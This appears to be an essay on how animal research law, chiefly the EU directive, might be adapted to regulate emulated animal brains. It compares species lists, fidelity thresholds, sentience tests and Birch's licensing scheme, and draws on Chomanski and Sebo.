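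| Annual statistics (Article 54) | One mouse | 1,000 mice |

Counting the copies as one animal may be less lenient than it looks because of the reuse rule. The rule bars putting a mouse through a second severe procedure if an unused animal could take its place, so 999 of the runs might break the law. The laboratory could reply that the copies all ran at once, in a single procedure, or that it has not emulated any other mouse, and the regulator could hardly tell it to use live mice instead.

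1,000 is the better count for weighing the harm. If the emulation can suffer, each copy suffers, and one copy's pain doesn't lessen another's. The copies receive different random numbers and would soon diverge, so they would count separately even if perfectly identical runs added up to only one experience.

The experiment's benefit, though, comes from studying only one mouse. The copies can show how much chance affects that mouse's response to the injury, but not how other mice would respond. Using more live mice also causes more harm, but it teaches the laboratory more about mice in general. Running more copies multiplies the harm while the sample stays at one, so an authority should ask for a much better reason for the thousandth copy than for the thousandth mouse.

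The authority would also be unsure whether the emulation can suffer. If it put the chance at 5% (an invented figure), the expected harm of hurting 1,000 copies would equal that of hurting 50 mice that certainly suffer. But the copies are alike in whatever matters for sentience, so almost certainly either all 1,000 would suffer or none would. Some regulators might reasonably worry more about a small chance of a very large harm than the expected harm suggests.

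The authority could limit the total simulated time that all copies spend in each severity class. Limiting the number of copies would not be enough, because the laboratory could run one copy, reset it and run it again until it had completed 1,000 days of injury. At a thousand times normal speed, this would take one day. With a limit on simulated time, the experiment would use 1,000 days of the laboratory's allowance for severe procedures, however the laboratory ran it.

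### When the simulation is the humane alternative

Under its replacement rule, the directive currently treats emulations as an alternative to using live animals. Article 13 forbids a procedure if EU legislation recognises a way to get the same result without live animals. Governments must also help to develop alternatives (Article 47), and the preamble names the full replacement of live animals as the final goal. If a laboratory replaced 1,000 injured mice with 1,000 injured emulations, the official statistics would show 1,000 fewer animals in severe pain.

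Sandberg accepts that computer models may replace many animal experiments. According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of another of his talks, the logical endpoint is a perfect copy, "the ideal lab animal". He then asks whether an experiment that is too painful for an animal might also be too painful for its emulation. MercatorNet describes testing a drug on an emulated hamster to see whether it causes pain or nausea, and remarks that the software would be useful only as long as it could suffer. That is an overstatement, since a model might predict nausea without feeling it. But a model that reproduces the hamster's brain more faithfully will be a better replacement for the hamster, and there will also be more reason to worry about the model.

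If Seth is right about conventional computers, there is no conflict. If he might be wrong, switching to emulations could still be worthwhile, depending on how likely each kind of mouse is to be sentient and how many emulations are used. Suppose a live mouse has a 95% chance of being sentient and an emulated mouse a 5% chance. If they would suffer equally, the expected harm to one live mouse equals the expected harm to 19 emulated ones. Replacing ten live mice with ten emulations would then greatly reduce the expected harm, but replacing them with 1,000 would multiply it by about five.

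Building the emulation would also harm animals. In the talk io9 reported on, Sandberg noted that accurate simulations will probably require tests on laboratory animals first. Some of that harm would not count as a procedure under the directive, whose definition excludes killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues. A laboratory that killed a mouse only to scan its brain would still have to kill it humanely.

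Article 13 of the directive could reduce the conflict. When researchers have a choice of procedures likely to give satisfactory results, it requires them to prefer the animals with the lowest capacity for pain and suffering. Applied to software, this would mean using the least brain-like model that can answer the question. Researchers would choose a network that only predicts how a mouse's visual cortex responds to films over an emulation of the cortex, and an emulation of the cortex over one of the whole brain.

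### Regulation and prohibition

A tripwire that halts work at the first emulated mouse would be much stricter than the law on real mice. The directive bars a laboratory from starting an experiment without approval, but the authority normally has to decide within 40 working days, or 55 for a complex project (Article 41). If the authority approves the experiment, the laboratory may carry it out even though it will hurt the mice.

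The directive's strictest rules on particular animals and on extreme suffering also have exceptions. Researchers may not normally use great apes (Article 8), but a member state can provisionally allow their use to save the species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease. It can also allow severe, lasting suffering for exceptional scientific reasons. In both cases, the state must immediately tell the European Commission, which either authorises the exception for a fixed period or makes the state revoke it (Article 55).

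The ape rule is the closest thing in the directive to a tripwire that stops work on a named species. But legislators based it on apes' closeness to humans and their social skills, not on sentience. The directive treats mice as capable of suffering too, but allows researchers to use them in large numbers. Someone who wants to ban mouse emulations because the directive protects mice would therefore have to explain why an emulated mouse deserves a stricter rule than a live one.

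The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in io9, argues that the first conscious machines would probably have serious mental defects, would experience those defects, and would have no political lobby to defend them. Chomanski describes a related worry, that researchers might create suffering on an enormous scale without being able to tell, and so not know to stop. Research on mice carries less of this risk, because a vet can recognise a mouse in pain and a laboratory cannot make a million mice by mistake.

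Sandberg wants caution but does not call for an end to emulation experiments. Chomanski also resists a ban, because it would give up any benefits of the research and might drive the work to unscrupulous people operating in secret. But he is not confident that animal law would do much better. He cites scholars who argue that the authorities underenforce the US Animal Welfare Act and that animals therefore suffer more than the Act permits. That is a good reason to doubt that adding emulations to the list would keep them safe.

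Metzinger's argument and the worry about scale could justify a halt, but neither depends on whether the emulated animal is a vertebrate. An emulated fruit fly could have the same kinds of defects, and would be easier to copy by the million because its brain is smaller. Anyone who accepts these arguments and thinks flies may be sentient has as much reason to halt work at the fly as at the mouse.

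## Ways to write an emulation tripwire from animal law

A legislature that wanted a tripwire for brain emulations could copy only the list of animals from a research statute, only the licensing system, or parts of both. The choice matters because these rules would give different results even for an ordinary fruit fly.

### Copying the list

The simplest rule would require an authority's approval before anyone runs a model of the brain of an animal protected by the European directive. The trigger would be the source animal's species and, where the directive's list specifies one, its age. Legislators would make the main decision when they adopt the list, so an inspector would only need to identify the animal that supplied the brain. The laboratory's records should show this before anyone writes code.

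But the list doesn't specify how much of the brain a model must copy. If any amount counts, even a student who models ten mouse neurons would need approval. Meanwhile, a developer could avoid the rule by scanning a fruit fly, or a fish larva that hasn't started to feed.

The directive covers only non-human animals, so a rule that copied its list word for word would also exclude emulated humans. Drafters who noticed this gap could close it with a few extra words.

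### Adding a minimum fidelity

Legislators could keep the list and also require a minimum likeness. An obvious candidate is the baseline that Zanichelli and colleagues propose, which includes an accurate connectome and nearly all of the brain's neurons. A whole emulated mouse would trigger this rule, but ten mouse neurons would not. A technical examiner would decide, using the developer's wiring data and neuron counts, and perhaps comparisons between the model's activity and recordings from live animals.

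Those comparisons would be hard to make. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating an emulation. They rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten. An examiner also cannot compare activity until somebody has run the model, and by then it may already have suffered. The authority would have to judge the developer's plans instead, and set the threshold low enough to allow for mistakes.

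A developer could also stop just short of the threshold, emulating 89% of the neurons if the law set it at 90%. The missing neurons might hardly matter. Birch (2024) notes in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that the human cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons, yet people born without one can develop normally apart from problems with movement. An emulation of a human brain without its cerebellum would have only about a fifth of the usual neurons, far below the threshold, but would probably keep most of what matters for sentience.

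Legislators could limit this kind of evasion by borrowing the directive's rule on young animals that will live past the cut-off. An incomplete model would then count if its developer planned to complete it.

### Testing the emulation itself

A third option is to drop the list and regulate any emulation that itself shows enough signs of sentience. The threshold might be five of the eight criteria, which is where the LSE reviewers recommend that the law treat an animal as sentient. A scientific panel would decide whether an emulation qualifies after experimenting on the running model.

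In his book, Birch suggests a similar test for a complete, neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse that moves around a virtual environment, or a real one in a robot's body. If the emulation behaves in the ways that led us to treat the animal as a sentience candidate, he thinks we must treat the emulation as one too. He accepts that sentience could depend on processes at a smaller scale than anyone needs to copy to reproduce the behaviour, but he doesn't think we should risk assuming that it does. His test still makes some use of the species, because the examiner learns from the animal which behaviour to look for.

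This rule could cover an emulated fly, which the European list would miss. Its main weakness is that a developer can build the model to fail the test. A developer could also decline to test it, so the law would have to require testing or presume that an untested emulation would pass. The panel might have to hurt an emulation to find out whether the law protects it.

### Licensing the work

Birch's main proposal is to regulate the work instead of the finished emulation. He wants a licensing scheme for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one by accident. To get a licence, a company would have to agree to a code of good practice, and help pay for one if none existed. He suggests that the code require a written rationale for the work and an independent panel to evaluate it. The company would also have to immediately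 publish any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal, and disclose how many sentience candidates it was creating.

British scientists must justify experiments on protected animals to a panel, so they cannot do the work in complete secrecy, though panel members must keep what they learn confidential. Birch suggests extending the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 to any organoid that is a sentience candidate, or passing a separate law modelled on it, since people might object to regulating human tissue under an act about animals.

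The licence goes with what Birch calls the run-ahead principle, which holds that regulation should go further than the risks of current technology justify, to account for risks the technology could credibly pose later. He fears that the first artificial sentience candidate may arrive without prior public discussion, as the atomic bomb did. For emulations, the principle might mean writing the code of practice for emulated flies and mice by the time somebody finishes emulating a worm, even though Birch would not count the emulated worm as a sentience candidate.

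Regulators who follow this principle may have to wait a long time for anything to regulate. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, aims to emulate every neuron of *C. elegans*. In 2014 its members put an early version into a Lego robot, which stopped moving forward when something triggered its nose sensor. Birch expected a much fuller emulation to follow soon, but none did, partly for lack of money and partly because the connectome leaves out so much. Still, a premature licensing scheme would inconvenience few people, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

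The hard part is deciding which work needs a licence. A broad definition would take in the whole AI industry, while one limited to the clearest routes to sentience would miss the language models that people argue about most. Birch admits he has not solved this problem, but it is less serious for a rule that covers only emulations, because he counts copying a sentience candidate's nervous system neuron by neuron among the clear routes. The regulator would need to know which animals are sentience candidates, so the licence would again depend on a list of species, though scientists could revise this one without waiting for a parliament.

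A company could evade the licence by working in secret, moving abroad, or insisting that its work carries no risk. Metzinger has called for a stricter rule, a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial experience or "indirectly and knowingly" risks it. Birch objects that the word "knowingly" would still allow that last excuse, because it would exempt a developer who is certain that software cannot feel, although we do not excuse a drunk driver for believing that he is driving safely.

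### Brains that belong to no animal

Programmers can build brains that no animal has had, and the four rules treat these brains very differently. The table shows which rules would apply to each, using the European list and assuming that any part of a listed animal's brain triggers the simplest rule.

| Emulation | Species list | List with minimum fidelity | Sentience criteria | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
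| Mouse cortex without a brainstem | Yes | No | Not unless software does the brainstem's job | Probably |
| Mouse without pain pathways | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Fly brain enlarged tenfold | No | No | If it passes the tests | Yes |
| Merged fly and fish circuits | Depends on the rule for mixtures | Unclear | If it passes the tests | Yes |
| Low-fidelity whole mouse | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably, with light conditions |

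**The mouse cortex.** An isolated cortex has no behaviour to observe, so most of the eight criteria are useless, but Birch's brainstem rule for organoids helps. Under this rule, an organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial part that does the same job also counts.

Birch chose the brainstem because scientists who disagree about where feelings arise can agree on its importance. Some think feelings arise in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Others place them in the cortex, but accept that in humans the brainstem has to activate the cortex. On either view, a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing, which is why doctors may remove organs from a registered donor who is brain-dead.

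An emulated mouse cortex with nothing attached would therefore not meet the rule. But cortex models need input, and a programmer might write a timer that raises and lowers the cortex's activity in a daily cycle. The timer might work well enough as an artificial brainstem if a real brainstem only keeps the cortex active, but not if feelings arise in the midbrain itself. As Birch words the rule, a good enough timer would probably count. That seems right for a precaution, though it means a few lines of code could turn an unregulated model into a regulated one.

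The rule also has limits when applied to software. Birch wrote it for living tissue, and the artificial brainstem he has in mind would regulate real neurons. A fully simulated brain that met the rule would still face Seth's objection that it is not alive, so meeting it would be weaker evidence of sentience than it is for an organoid. Failing it would not rule out sentience either, because Birch allows for other ways to become a candidate. He was alarmed by an experiment that kept cortical organoids for ten months and recorded increasingly strong bursts of activity. A statistical model trained only on premature babies' brain waves could estimate the older organoids' ages better than chance. Birch warns that this does not make the organoids equivalent to babies' brains, but a licensing authority would have reason to want to know if a cortex model behaved the same way.

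The directive would still protect a mouse edited to be born unable to feel pain, because it is a vertebrate, and a rule that copied the directive's list would also cover an emulation of that mouse. The eight criteria work poorly for this mouse. All but one concern harm or relief from it, so the mouse would fail nearly all of them, even though it might still suffer in other ways.

The editing might not remove pain either. People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, and Birch cites this phantom pain as a reason to worry that an organoid with no body could develop pain circuits that activate unpredictably. Deleting the nerves that carry pain signals into an emulated brain would leave such circuits in place. A developer would have to find and remove them too, and might then argue that the connectome was no longer accurate enough to meet the minimum fidelity.

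An emulated fly brain enlarged to ten times its normal number of neurons would have about 1.4 million, more than a bee and 14 times as many as a zebrafish larva, but it would still be outside the European list. Adding a minimum fidelity makes its position stranger, because the model has far more than 90% of a fly's neuron count, but most of its neurons correspond to nothing in any fly. Birch would not treat the extra neurons as decisive. Under his licensing scheme, the developer would already have needed permission to emulate the fly at its normal size.

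A species list would need a rule for models that combine brain circuits from different species. Suppose fish are listed and flies are not, and a programmer connects the circuits that a fly uses for learning to the brainstem of a fish. If the rule required most of the neurons to come from listed species, the programmer could avoid it by adding fly neurons until the fish neurons were a minority. If any listed source were enough, one small fish circuit would bring the whole model under the rule. An examiner also could not measure the combined model's fidelity, because there is no original brain to compare it with.

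Birch considers a living version of this problem, in which somebody connects the whole brainstem of a mouse to a human organoid. He would treat the result as a sentience candidate because it might have the same midbrain mechanisms that make us take sentience seriously in people born with almost no cortex. His reasoning depends on what the parts do, not on which animal they came from, so it applies equally to the fly and the fish.

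**The low-fidelity mouse.** The simplest rule works worst for a model of a whole mouse brain with mostly guessed wiring, because it would treat that model exactly like a perfect copy. Adding a minimum fidelity to the rule solves this. Under a licensing system, the authority could approve the model with few conditions, but it would still have to read the application.

### Chomanski on the Animal Welfare Act

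Chomanski examines what would happen if the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to emulations of animals. The act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and he asks who could guarantee that emulated animals would not be excluded too. He adds that the act is weakly enforced and that some critics think it makes animals worse off. He doubts that similar laws would protect emulations when this one fails so many real animals.

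These complaints rest on Chomanski's assumption that the people who write and enforce rules are about as selfish and ill-informed as the people they regulate. He therefore looks for arrangements that would make protecting an emulation profitable. For emulated humans, he imagines competing protection agencies that the emulations would pay from their earnings. An emulated mouse has no earnings and cannot sign a contract, so he suggests letting third parties sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages.

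The threat of a lawsuit would give developers a reason to treat their emulations well, and give outsiders a reason to look for abuse. Chomanski recognizes that those outsiders would also have a financial interest in abuse happening. He thinks other institutions, such as developers' liability insurers, might limit the damage. An insurer would presumably want to see how a laboratory treated its emulations before setting a price.

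These lawsuits could help to enforce a tripwire, but they could not replace one. A court would still need a law that said which emulations count and what people may not do to them. The plaintiff would also have to find out that the emulation existed. Chomanski suggests that protection agencies might discover secret laboratories by monitoring their energy use. This might work for a large project, but a single mouse emulation would probably use too little electricity to stand out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need one to two terabytes of memory. Four to seven of the largest graphics processors in their comparison could hold that much.

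Chomanski's objections apply mainly to one statute, which excludes rats and mice. The European directive covers them, so a rule that copied its list would not repeat the exclusion. Weak enforcement would undermine any of the four rules, and Birch's licence would probably suffer most, because it depends on officials' judgement at every stage. Chomanski warns that interest groups could capture a body that licensed emulations. He also notes that researchers lack workable criteria for judging how well ethics boards for human research perform.

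One part of his argument does apply to species lists in general. Each animal is listed separately, so a lobby can have one removed without challenging the principle behind the rest, as happened with laboratory mice in the United States. Exempting one animal from a general test for sentience is harder, though a determined legislature could do it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed that an AI system that may be conscious should have the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch points out that this would leave the AI with no protection in a country where laboratory rats have none.

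### Sebo's argument from risk

Some philosophers would object to any list that leaves out flies. In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025), Sebo argues that the law should treat many insects and some future AI systems as legal persons, meaning beings that can hold rights or duties. He does not claim to know that they are sentient.

Sebo first argues that species membership is not a reasonable basis for legal rights. Any reasonable basis, such as an individual's capacities or place in a community, would include at least some animals. We cannot be certain which beings have the relevant capacities, but we take other risks into account without being certain that harm will occur. Driving drunk is wrong even though the chance of hurting anyone may be only one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Sebo thinks there is a realistic chance that many insects and future AI systems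 can be harmed, so the law should give them at least minimal protection for their own sakes.

This would not give a fly the rights of a human, because Sebo allows rights to vary in content and strength with a being's interests. A mouse, for example, has no right to practise journalism, and its right not to suffer may be weaker than ours. Sebo concedes that his argument has few immediate practical implications. His opponents fear a slippery slope, which he proposes to dive down "headfirst". New York's highest court used the slippery slope argument in 2022 when it refused to recognise an elephant called Happy as a legal person.

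The comparison with drunk driving shows that a small risk can matter, but not how much the law should do about it. Sober drivers also kill people, and we let them drive because the benefits are large and the risk is small enough. Drunk driving adds a lot of risk for almost no benefit. Running an emulation that might replace hundreds of live mice is more like sober driving, so a licence with conditions seems to fit it better than a ban. Sebo could accept this, since he claims only that a risk should always be a factor in the decision and will sometimes settle it.

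Even this modest claim is a problem for two of the rules. In the invented figures used earlier, the faithful fly had a 6% chance of being sentient and the crude mouse a little under 1%, so both deserve some consideration if a one in a thousand chance is enough. But the European list leaves out the fly, and a minimum fidelity would leave out the crude mouse.

Under Sebo's approach, an emulation could also, as a legal person, have its own claim, which a human representative would have to bring, whereas Chomanski would let an outsider sue. American courts generally require that the claimant has suffered a specific harm, that the defendant caused it, and that a favourable verdict is likely to remedy it. An emulation that a laboratory has injured and then deleted would have trouble meeting the last requirement, and a court could do more good by stopping the next run.

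### Is the list worth keeping?

The best argument for a species list is that people can apply it early and with little effort. An inspector can learn which animal a laboratory plans to scan, years before there is an emulation to test. The developer has no say in the answer, and nobody has to decide whether Chalmers or Seth is right about consciousness. Animal research authorities and the scientists they inspect already know how to work with such lists.

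However, existing lists contain political compromises that have nothing to do with emulations, and they change slowly, as the case of crabs shows. These are good reasons not to adopt a statute's list by reference, but weaker reasons not to have a list at all, because legislators could write a new one for emulations. It might start with Birch's sentience candidates, and a minister could have the power to amend it by order.

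A species list doesn't measure how faithfully a program emulates an animal, which is a more serious fault because no choice of animals can correct it. Even if the list rightly ranks a mouse above a worm, we need another test to decide whether a particular program is anything like a mouse. That test will be harder to apply and easier to evade than the list.

The list's main advantage may also shrink over time. The list works best when a laboratory scans one animal and builds one model from the scan. The zebrafish model simZFish already combines data from dozens of fish, and once a connectome is public, a programmer can download it and build a model without handling an animal. If that programmer enlarges the brain or adds circuits from another species, the inspector may have no tissue to check, only the programmer's account of where each part came from.
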